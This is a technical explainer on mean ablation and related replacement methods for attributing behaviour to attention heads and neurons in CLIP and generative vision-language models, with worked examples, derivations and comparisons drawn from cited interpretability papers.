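# Mean ablation and sparse component attribution in vision-language models

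## The models, their components and what ablation measures

Mean ablation is a way to find which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher replaces one part's output with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how far performance falls. Repeating this for every part gives a ranking. The researcher then runs a harder test, checking whether the network keeps the behaviour with only the top-ranked parts and loses it without them. Sparse component attribution is the search for a small set of parts that passes this test.

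Vision-language models (VLMs) take in both images and text. Contrastive VLMs score how well an image and a text match, and generative VLMs write text about an image.

### Contrastive models

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector in one shared space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the match between an image $I$ and a text $t$ as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

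$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Training on batches of captioned images raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

The trained model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a Chihuahua", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the prediction is the class whose vector is most similar to the image vector. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes the text encoder as a generator of weights for a linear classifier. This linearity is useful for analyzing the model's parts, because if the image vector is a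 sum of pieces, each class's score is the sum of the pieces' scores, up to a scaling factor shared by all classes.

Most of the work on heads uses CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). The ViT cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds one learned token, the class token. A linear projection of the class token's final state gives the image representation. Other CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder instead.

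### Generative models

A generative VLM usually has an image encoder, a projector and a language model (the decoder), in that order. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) calls this the dominant design and gives the figures for one much-studied example, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its image encoder is a CLIP model, which turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 visual tokens. The projector, a small two-layer network, maps each token to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the word vectors in the decoder, Vicuna-7B. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) explains that the visual tokens then pass through the same layers as the text. The decoder computes a raw score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

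Models with this layout differ in how they were trained. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) compares three of them and notes that the decoder of Qwen2-7B-VL started from a text-only language model, while Gemma-3's trained on images from the beginning. A few models use a different layout. In MOSS-VL, image information enters through 12 separate cross-attention layers, and the other 36 layers process no visual tokens (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). Results about which heads carry image information in a LLaVA-style decoder would need to be reconsidered for MOSS-VL.

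### The residual stream and what adds to it

Both kinds of transformer keep a running vector at each token position. Every layer adds something to this vector and nothing overwrites it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for it. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

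$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, $m^{(i)}$ that of the MLP block, and $r^{(0)}$ the token's initial embedding. Unrolling this gives a final state that is exactly the initial embedding plus every later addition, a point that *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) makes for generative VLMs and Gandelsman and colleagues make for CLIP's image encoder. (One wrinkle is that a normalisation step rescales the final state before the model computes its output, so the sum is exact for the stream and only nearly so for the output.)

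The terms of the sum are not independent, because each layer computes its addition from what earlier layers have added. A component therefore has a direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the output, and an indirect effect, which comes from changing what later components do. An experimenter can ablate either path, and the choice matters a great deal.

The attention block splits further into attention heads. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's work in three steps. The head multiplies the vector at every position by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each position $i$, it then computes a weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where the attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. Finally, it multiplies this sum by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. A head therefore moves information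 between positions, for instance from an image patch to the last word of a question. Running each head separately and summing the results is mathematically equivalent to the usual textbook presentation, which treats the heads of a layer as one concatenated object. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

Neurons live in the MLP block. The block expands the vector at one position to a larger width, applies a non-linearity to each number separately, and projects back down. A neuron is one of those numbers after the non-linearity. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, write its contribution to the stream as

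$$\Delta r_i = z_i\,W_{\text{down}}[i,:]$$

The activation $z_i$ is a single number that depends on the input, and it multiplies a fixed row of weights. So a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, whereas a head can add quite different vectors on different inputs. The choice to take the activation before the down-projection matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units to account for a grammatical behaviour when they counted these activations than when they counted the coordinates of the MLP block's output. In CLIP-ResNet, which has no MLP block, researchers use "neuron" for one channel of the last convolutional block.

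VLM decoders have several hundred times as many neurons as attention heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads...* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) uses three small VLMs whose decoders have 272 heads (Gemma3-4B, 34 layers of 8), 832 (Ministral3-3B, 26 layers of 32) and 1,152 (InternVL3.5-4B, 36 layers of 32). *Ministral 3* (2026) lists 9,216 neurons per layer for the Ministral decoder, or 239,616 in all. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads (*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, 2026) and 352,256 neurons (*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

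These totals make percentages easy to misread. One per cent of the heads is about three heads in Gemma3-4B and about twelve in InternVL3.5-4B, while one per cent of LLaVA's neurons is about 3,500 neurons. Researchers usually leave the image encoder out of the denominator, though Gemma's has 432 heads, more than its decoder. Some also count a component once per token position. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a set of 26 heads behind one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. That is 18% of the heads, but they report it as 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. Both figures are correct, but the gap between the two ways of counting can be much larger in a VLM with hundreds of visual tokens.

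### The ablation gap and its metrics

To ablate a component is to run the model with that component's value swapped for one that carries less information about the input, or none. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component $A$ as a gap:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{M},A)=\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A})-\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the full model, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A}$ is the same model with $A$ ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a performance metric the researcher chooses. Li and Janson use a loss, so a positive gap means damage. Wang, Hu and Jiang use scores where higher is better, so they reverse the subtraction. Both leave the weights unchanged, so the gap measures how much this trained network relies on $A$, not whether a network could learn to work without it.

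Accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right, is the natural metric for zero-shot classification with CLIP. It is easy to interpret but coarse, because an ablation can remove most of the correct class's margin over the other classes without changing accuracy, as long as the correct class still ranks first.

The logit difference picks up that lost margin:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\text{logit}(\text{right answer})-\text{logit}(\text{chosen wrong answer})$$

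Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary and the wrong one is John. The model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and it assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Under the softmax, a difference of 3.56 on one sentence makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John ($e^{3.56}\approx 35$). The average probability of the right name was still only 49%, since many other words could follow.

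The metric needs a single-token answer and a plausible alternative to compare it with. Stöhr and colleagues asked their VLMs whether one object was left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. For the last pair, they instructed the models to reply "front" or "back", because "in front of" takes several tokens. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, had ten generative VLMs name the main object in a photograph, a task with no obvious alternative answer. They used the logit of the right word minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. For captions, where the output is a full sentence, Wang, Hu and Jiang use the benchmark's own scoring instead.

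### Two scores from one formula

Suppose the ranking has produced a candidate set of components, $C$. To test it as a set, let $b(H)$ be the average behaviour (say, the logit difference) when only the components in $H$ are intact and all the others are ablated. Then $b(M)$ is the behaviour of the untouched model and $b(\varnothing)$ the behaviour with everything ablated. The normalised score is

$$F(H)=\frac{b(H)-b(\varnothing)}{b(M)-b(\varnothing)}$$

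It equals 1 when keeping $H$ does as well as the whole model and 0 when it does no better than keeping nothing. Setting $H=C$ gives the sufficiency score, which is the share of the behaviour that remains when the experimenter keeps $C$ and ablates the rest. Setting $H=M\setminus C$ gives the necessity score, for which the experimenter ablates $C$ instead. A *low* necessity score therefore means that $C$ is necessary. The names of these scores vary from paper to paper.

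| | Sufficiency score | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|
| Components left intact | only $C$ | everything except $C$ |
| Value for an ideal set | 1 | 0 |
| Name in Stöhr and colleagues | sufficiency | necessity |
| Name in Arora and colleagues | faithfulness | completeness |
| Name in Kim and colleagues | faithfulness | completeness |

An invented example shows why one score cannot replace the other. Let the full model have a logit difference of 5 and the fully ablated model 1. With only $C$ intact the difference is 2, and with only $C$ ablated it is 1.2. The sufficiency score is $(2-1)/(5-1)=0.25$ and the necessity score is $(1.2-1)/(5-1)=0.05$. Ablating $C$ removes almost all of the behaviour, but $C$ alone recovers only a quarter of it. This happens when the components in $C$ depend on the outputs of other components. The reverse happens when the network has redundant components, so that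 a set can be sufficient by itself even though the model performs well without it.

If each component added its own fixed amount to the behaviour, the two scores would sum to 1, and measuring one would give the other. Here they sum to 0.30. A sum well under 1 suggests that components inside and outside the set depend on each other. Redundancy would tend to produce a sum well over 1.

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When Stöhr and colleagues ablated the single top-ranked head in Gemma3-4B, the score went negative on some datasets because the model then favoured the wrong answer. Gemma answers front-or-behind questions at chance level, so the denominator, $b(M)-b(\varnothing)$, is close to zero there and small fluctuations cause large changes in the score. In earlier work on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues compared the set's average logit difference with the whole model's, without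 normalising.

A harder problem in comparing papers is that $b(\varnothing)$ depends on what full ablation disables. For Stöhr and colleagues, it disables every head in the decoder. Kim and colleagues block only the flow of information from image tokens to text tokens, so their fully ablated model is still a working language model but cannot use the image. A sufficiency score of 0.8 is much easier to reach in the second case than in the first. The formula also does not require mean ablation. Nikankin and colleagues use it with activations from a different input, and treat a set as sufficient once it passes 80%, a threshold that is only a convention.

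### Where mean replacement came from

Li and Janson cite *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) as the source for mean ablation. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from convolutional image classifiers by fixing each filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They chose the mean because it stops information from passing through the filter while keeping the average signal that later layers receive. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the ten most important lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the twenty most important lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty at random did not change it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already compared the mean with zero as a replacement and found that zero did less damage in its small image classifiers.

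Wang and colleagues extended the method to attention heads in 2022. They objected to replacing a head's output with zero because zero is an arbitrary value and because later parts of the network may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. Replacing the output with its mean removes what varies across the averaged inputs and preserves what they share. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation to CLIP's image encoder, restricting it to direct effects and measuring the drop in zero-shot accuracy. Kim and colleagues then applied it to the heads of generative VLMs in 2025, as did Stöhr and colleagues in 2026.

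## How mean ablation is carried out

Mean ablation uses two sets of inputs. The researcher computes the average on a reference set and measures the damage on a test set, and the two can be the same set. For a single component the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the reference set.
2. Run the untouched model on every input in the set and record the component's output each time.
3. Average the recorded outputs. The result, $\mu$, is a fixed vector for a head and a fixed number for a neuron.
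4. Run the model on the test inputs with $\mu$ in place of whatever the component computes.
5. Compare the model's performance with that of the untouched model on the same test inputs.

Steps 2 and 4 use hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point and can record or overwrite the value there. Stöhr and colleagues place the hooks just before each layer's output matrix, where the heads' outputs sit side by side in one long vector, rather than after it, where they have been added together. The matrix is linear, so averaging before it gives the same result as averaging after it.

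One pass over the reference set is enough to compute every component's mean, so most of the computation is in step 4. Ablating each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads in turn on 200 questions takes 204,800 reruns. Measuring direct effects takes much less computation. CLIP's image vector is a sum, so a researcher can save its terms from one ordinary run, replace one with its mean and add them up again without rerunning any layer.

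### Which mean

The simplest method is to compute one average per component over all inputs and all token positions. This is enough for direct effects in CLIP's image encoder, since only the class token's position feeds the output. In a generative model, however, pooling across positions is a problem. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, a question of about 20 tokens follows 576 visual tokens, so about 97% of a pooled average would come from image positions. Ablating a component at the last word of the question would then replace its output with one typical of an image token.

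A finer option is to compute a separate average for each token position. Li and Janson computed these averages over 20,000 text samples. They note that the output at the first position never depends on the input, so ablating it there changes nothing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, also used a separate mean for each token when they replaced neuron activations.

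Averaging by position only makes sense if a position has the same role in every input. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates in their GPT-2 work, and the fifth word might be a verb in one and a name in another, so they averaged only within a template. Images can cause a similar problem because some models cut large ones into a variable number of crops. Stöhr and colleagues resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and switched off cropping in Gemma and InternVL, which gave every image the same number of visual tokens. They were using a different technique, which copies activations between paired images, but a per-position mean would need the same precaution.

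For the ablation, Stöhr and colleagues used two averages per head, one over image tokens and one over text tokens. This avoids the 97% problem but removes more than a per-position mean does. If a head always adds one vector at the top-left patch and a different one at the bottom-right patch, whatever the picture shows, a per-position mean keeps both vectors in place. A single image-token mean puts the same average vector at every patch, which erases the difference. Similarly, the text-token mean takes anything a head regularly adds only at the last word of the prompt and spreads it across all text tokens. Some of the damage from this version of ablation may therefore come from losing these positional patterns rather than information about the particular image.

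Kim and colleagues averaged something else. Besides the value vector that it moves, an attention head computes a query and a key at each position, and the match between one position's query and another's key sets the attention weight. Kim and colleagues recorded the keys and values of the image tokens for 100 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and averaged them. To ablate a head, they put these averages in place of the current image's keys and values, left the text tokens' keys and values alone, and recomputed the attention weights:

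$$K_{\text{img}}\leftarrow \bar K_{\text{img}},\qquad V_{\text{img}}\leftarrow \bar V_{\text{img}}$$

Mean ablation replaces the head's image keys and values with their averages over 100 other images. This blocks only the image-to-text flow, since the head still attends from word to word as before. The more common way to cut that flow is attention knockout, which forces the attention weights on image tokens to zero. Attention weights must sum to 1, so if a head had 70% of its attention on the image, knockout makes every remaining weight more than three times as large. Using averaged keys and values avoids this side effect.

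Kim and colleagues' ablation tests a narrower question than replacing the head's whole output would, because the ablated head's output still depends on the words and on whatever the text positions already hold. Suppose an earlier head has copied "dog" from the image to one word, and this head passes it on to the last word. Their ablation leaves that second step intact, while replacing the whole output would remove it.

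The last variant has no reference set. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, a method for finding and rescaling influential heads, replaced a head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, on the same input:

$$\tilde A_h=\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h'\neq h}A_{h'}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. They scored the head by the change in the probability of the correct answer. In 2026, Wang, Hu and Jiang used the same replacement in HONES, a neuron-ranking method, with the drop in a task's own metric as the score. They preferred it to zero ablation because it causes fewer unnatural activations.

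Both papers describe this as replacement by a mean, but unlike in mean ablation as defined so far, the replacement still depends on the input. If three heads in a layer all encode that the cup is left of the plate, replacing one with the average of the others restores part of that information, so the replaced head looks less important than it is.

The sibling-head mean also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates for each head. V-SEAM's formula averages the heads' outputs before the output matrix. Each head has its own slice of that matrix, so the third coordinate of one head's output has no particular relation to the third coordinate of another's. Rotating one head's value space and undoing the rotation in its slice of the output matrix would change the sibling-head average without changing the function the model computes. An average over a reference set does not have this problem,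 because it rotates along with the head. If the 31 other heads in a LLaVA layer had unrelated outputs of similar length, their average would also be about 18% as long as one of them ($1/\sqrt{31}$), so the replacement might in practice be close to zero. Scores from V-SEAM and HONES are best treated as coming from a related but different intervention.

### What the replacement removes and what it keeps

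A mean over a reference set keeps what the inputs share. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head in GPT-2 that outputs a name. Its average output over many sentences no longer indicates which name, but still indicates that the next word should be a name.

A small hypothetical model illustrates this consequence. It answers "left" or "right" to a set of questions, and each answer is correct for half of them. It chooses "left" when its left-minus-right score is positive. Head A adds 2 to the score on every input. Head B adds 1 when the object is on the left and subtracts 1 when it is on the right. The rest of the model subtracts 2.

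| Left-minus-right score | Object on the left | Object on the right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| Head A replaced by zero | −1 | −3 | 50% |
| Head A replaced by its mean (2) | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| Head B replaced by its mean (0) | 0 | 0 | chance |

Head A carries no information about the image. Replacing its output with zero still halves the accuracy, because that output is a constant that cancels a bias in the rest of the model. Mean ablation gives A a score of exactly zero and assigns all the importance to B. That score is right if the question is whether the model needs A to compute anything, but wrong if the question is whether the model needs A's output to work.

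DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, has four learned tokens called registers alongside its image patches. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers' values after every layer. With zeros, accuracy at classifying images into 1,000 categories fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. With the registers' mean values, it was 62.1%. The registers do vary between images, and the image's class can be decoded from them, but classification accuracy did not depend on that variation. Mean ablation can still do harm, since replacing the class token with its mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance and no better than with zeros.

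### Why the score must depend on the right answer

In the table, replacing head B with its mean lowers the score by 1 when the object is on the left and raises it by 1 when it is on the right. The average change is zero, even though B is the only head that distinguishes the two cases. This result does not depend on the particular numbers in the table. The following derivation is the author's own.

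Let $c(x)$ be the vector a component adds to the stream on input $x$, and let $\mu=\mathbb{E}[c(x)]$ be its average over the reference set. Consider the direct effect only, and suppose the model's score for some fixed answer is a fixed linear readout $u$ of the stream. Mean ablation then changes that score by

$$\delta(x)=u\cdot\big(\mu-c(x)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta(x)]=u\cdot(\mu-\mu)=0$$

The change caused by mean ablation averages to zero over the reference set for every component and every fixed readout. If a head in CLIP raises the "dog" score on pictures of dogs, ablating it lowers that score on dogs and raises it on everything else, and these changes cancel exactly.

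Now let the readout follow the correct answer $y$ of each input, so that it is $u_y$: the "dog" direction on pictures of dogs and the "truck" direction on pictures of trucks. The average *drop* in the correct answer's score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_y\cdot(c-\mu)\big]=\mathbb{E}[u_y\cdot c]-\mathbb{E}[u_y]\cdot\mathbb{E}[c]=\mathrm{Cov}(u_y,c)$$

where the covariance of two vectors means the sum of the covariances of their matching coordinates. The score is positive when the component pushes towards "dog" more than usual on pictures of dogs, towards "truck" more than usual on pictures of trucks, and so on. A constant component scores zero. So does one that varies a great deal in ways unrelated to the answer, for example with the brightness of the photograph. A component that tends to push away from the right answer scores below zero. In the invented model, $u_y$ is +1 or −1 and so is head B's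 output, and their covariance is 1, which is exactly what the right answer loses in both columns of the table.

This is why researchers measure the damage with accuracy or with a score for the correct answer, such as the logit difference. Averaging the logit for "left" over all questions would have given head B a score of zero.

Ablation can change accuracy without changing the average margin. For example, setting head A's output to zero lowers the right answer's margin by 2 for left-hand objects and raises it by 2 for right-hand ones, so accuracy halves while the average margin stays the same.

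The derivation treats the readout as linear, which is only approximately true because of the normalisation step before the output. Gandelsman and colleagues leave this step out of their main equations and treat it in an appendix. If the test set differs from the reference set, the term $u\cdot(\mu-\mu_{\text{test}})$ is left over, where $\mu_{\text{test}}$ is the component's average on the test inputs. For indirect effects, the cancellation can fail altogether because later layers respond non-linearly to the replacement. The average change in a fixed score then need not be zero, but it is still weak evidence of whether the component helps.

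### Choosing the reference set

Grouping the covariance by answer shows how much depends on the reference set. If a share $p_k$ of the inputs has answer $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the component's average over those inputs, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_y,c)=\sum_k p_k\,u_k\cdot(\mu_k-\mu)$$

A component's average direct effect on a class score depends only on the gap between its average for that class and its overall average $\mu$. If a researcher tests on pictures of dogs and also takes the mean over pictures of dogs, then $\mu$ equals $\mu_{\text{dog}}$, the gap is zero, and no component has any average direct effect on the "dog" score. This happens because the replacement value keeps the information about dogs that a mean over all images would have removed.

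Reference sets between these extremes give intermediate results. Suppose a head adds 4 to the margin of "cat" over "truck" on any picture of an animal and 0 on any other picture. If half the reference images show animals, the head's mean contribution is 2, and ablating it lowers the margin on a picture of a cat by 2. If all of them show animals, the mean is 4 and ablating the head leaves the margin unchanged. Ablation with the mixed set can therefore detect heads that respond to animals in general, but with the all-animal set that response is part of the baseline, so ablation finds only the heads that tell one animal from another.

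Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as their Mary-and-John task but with three unrelated names. They did so because every sentence in the task repeats one of the names, and a mean over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which helps the model answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude more generally that the ablation partly defines the task. Researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name at all should not use a mean that leaves it intact.

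A head's mean also depends on the balance of answers in the reference set. Stöhr and colleagues' datasets have the same number of questions for each of the two opposite answers, so a head's mean lies halfway between its average outputs for the two. In the invented model, if 90% of the reference questions had the answer "left", head B's mean would be 0.8 instead of 0, and the ablated model would answer "left" every time. It would score 90% on a test set with the same imbalance, so B would seem to matter very little.

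It is less clear how many inputs the average needs. Parodi and colleagues varied the number from 100 to 5,000 images and saw accuracy change by at most 0.1 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found that the number mattered more when they re-tested the set of heads from Wang and colleagues, who had averaged over only about seven examples per template. With everything else ablated, the set appeared to perform better as Miller and colleagues averaged over more examples.

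Sampling error may explain the difference. The error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 38% of the component's normal spread with 7 inputs, 10% with 100 and 1.4% with 5,000. DINO's registers have little variation that matters, so an error in their mean does little harm. Testing a small set of heads means ablating all the others at once, and their errors can add up. By this reasoning, Kim and colleagues' 100 images are probably enough for ablating one head but may not be enough for ablating hundreds.

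Overlap with the test set is also a problem when the reference set is small. If a test input is one of seven averaged to get the mean, a seventh of its own signal remains after ablation. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues computed means and measured accuracy on the same ImageNet validation images, but with 50,000 images the overlap has a negligible effect. In their 2024 neuron experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues avoided the overlap by computing the mean from about 5,000 training images and testing on the validation set.

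## How the replacement value changes the result

A head's importance score depends on the value that replaces its output during ablation, so two researchers can get different scores for the same head even if they use the same questions and metric. The mean is one of six common replacement values.

| Replacement | What goes in place of the component's value | Depends on the current input? |
|---|---|---|
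| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | its average over a reference set | No |
| Peak | its most common value over a reference set | No |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | No |
| Resampled | its value on another input, drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | its value on an edited copy of the current input | Yes |

For counterfactual replacement, the researcher edits the input so that it differs only in the property being studied. For the Mary-and-John sentences, this means putting new names into the same sentence. For a question about left and right, it could mean using a matching picture with the object on the other side.

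Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. The methods in the first five rows meet this definition. Counterfactual replacement is partial because the edited copy shares most of its content with the original input, so the replacement value can still carry useful information about that input. It also needs a suitable edit for every input, which may be hard or impossible to find for some tasks.

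### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by what the replacement adds. The replacement can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the other components' outputs and push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

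To find out how much a model relies on a component's information, a researcher wants to measure only the effect of deleting that information. Every total ablation deletes all of it, so any difference in damage between two total ablations must come from spoofing.

We can use the invented left-or-right model to see how large the difference gets. The whole model's left-minus-right score is +1 or −1, the same as head B's contribution. If we treat this score as log-odds, we can measure the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. In the second row of the table, head B is five times as strong.

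| Average loss | Untouched model | Head B replaced by its mean | Head B resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head B adds ±1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Head B adds ±5 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.51 |

Accuracy is at chance in all four ablated cases. With the mean, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. With a resampled value, it is confident every time but wrong half the time, and the loss from those errors grows with its confidence. Li and Janson describe the extreme case of a completely certain model. Without the component's information, it should answer 50–50, for a loss of log 2, but with a value from the wrong input, its loss is infinite.

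Some metrics do not register this difference at all. Take a component's direct effect on the right answer's score, $u_y\cdot c$, with the same notation as before. Replacing $c$ with any constant $a$ lowers that score on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[u_y\cdot c]-\mathbb{E}[u_y]\cdot a$$

Resampling lowers the average score by exactly as much as mean ablation does, because resampled values average to the mean. If the score is a logit difference between two equally common answers, $\mathbb{E}[u_y]$ is zero, the term with $a$ disappears, and all five total ablations give the same result. So the replacement value matters when a researcher measures accuracy or loss, or when later layers recompute their outputs from it.

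### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimises

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x,a),\,\mathcal{M}(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the untouched model's. The untouched model's distance from itself is zero, so $g(a)$ is already the ablation gap.

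Li and Janson prove that no input-independent replacement has a smaller gap than $a^*$. Let the replacement be a random value $R$, drawn independently of the input. Its gap is an average over both inputs and values of $R$, and one can take that average in two stages, first over inputs with $R$ fixed at some value $a$ and then over $R$. Because $R$ is independent of the input, fixing it does not change which inputs are likely, so the first stage gives exactly $g(a)$. The whole gap is therefore an average of $g$ over the values of $R$, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

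$$g(a^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big]$$

Zero, mean and peak ablation are the special cases where $R$ always takes the same value. The argument does not hold for counterfactual replacement, because fixing the replacement changes which inputs are likely.

Any excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, because the optimal constant deletes just as much information and harms performance less. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. If the search doesn't reach the true minimum, they underestimate the excess.

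The mean is the best constant when the loss is squared distance and the model's output is linear in the component's value, with coefficients that are independent of that value. In that case, the best constant is the one with the smallest average squared distance to the component's actual values, which is their mean. Direct effects in CLIP's image encoder roughly meet the linearity condition because the image vector is a sum, but indirect effects generally do not.

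Li and Janson tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on the Mary-and-John task, using every replacement listed above except peak ablation. The first column of figures below gives, for the median component, the gap from optimal ablation as a share of the gap from each other method. The second gives each method's rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which is 1 when both methods rank the components in the same order.

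| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. The replacement value affects the order of the components much less than the size of the gaps. Mean and resampled ablation agree with the counterfactual ranking about equally well, even though resampling inflates the typical gap more, and only zero ablation does clearly worse. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the reference because they think it isolates deletion better than the other earlier methods when a good edit exists, but it is not ground truth.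 Using the mean seems to do fairly little harm to a ranking, but an estimate of how much a component contributes could be off by a factor of three.

### Objections to a tuned constant

The main worry about optimal ablation, which Li and Janson raise themselves, is that it can make the ablated model perform too well. If several routes through the network lead to the same answer, a tuned constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is about what training should produce, and the tasks they used to test small sets of components (the Mary-and-John sentences and choosing a year later than a given one) are not complex.

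Li and Janson searched for small sets of connections between components that reproduce GPT-2's behaviour when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections kept on the Mary-and-John task, the best set's gap from the full model was 62% lower with tuned constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled values. They conclude that small sets explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests had suggested, but the same numbers could arise if the tuned constants were themselves producing part of the behaviour.

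They also compared automatically found sets with the one Wang and colleagues built by hand for this task. Because the hand-built set came from a close study of the mechanism, it should score near the best for its size on a good measure. With optimal ablation's tuned constants, an automatic search found a set whose gap was only 29% lower than the hand-built set's. With the other replacements, it found smaller sets whose gaps were 84 to 85% lower. This favours optimal ablation, but not decisively, because a method that repairs any reasonable set would also reduce the difference between a good set and the best one.

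Tuning also cannot remove all spoofing. If a component always sends a strong and specific signal, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown". One remedy is dropout, which switches off random components during training so that the model learns to treat zero as missing information. But training with dropout produces a different model from the one under study, and Li and Janson expect it to spread each computation over more components, which would make small sets harder to find.

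A more practical problem is the compute needed to find the best constants. Unlike the means, they depend on which other components the researcher is ablating, so each new candidate set needs its own optimisation.

### Zero against mean in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacements in an image classifier and in language models. They ablated individual coordinates of a head's output before the output matrix and called each one an attention neuron. Most attention neurons have values spread symmetrically around zero, but a minority centre on another value or have two peaks. The mean of a two-peaked neuron can be a value it rarely takes. They therefore proposed peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's values into narrow bins and replaces the neuron's value with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

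They removed coordinates at random and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures for a vision transformer, and on predicting the next token for the language model Mistral 7B. With half of the coordinates removed, the results were:

| Accuracy | Vision transformer | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80.32% | 60.05% |
| Peak | 47.72% | 51.30% |
| Mean | 48.65% | 49.71% |
| Zero | 48.65% | 48.03% |
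| Resampled | 39.29% | 17.93% to 27.01% |

In the vision transformer, Pochinkov and colleagues found no detectable difference between peak, mean and zero ablation. Accuracy varied by several points depending on which coordinates they happened to remove, far more than it varied between these three methods. Resampling lowered accuracy more, but they took the resampled values from images of random pixels, so this result is weak evidence about resampling from other photographs. Because they removed coordinates at random, the experiment measures average damage and does not show whether the methods would rank components in the same order.

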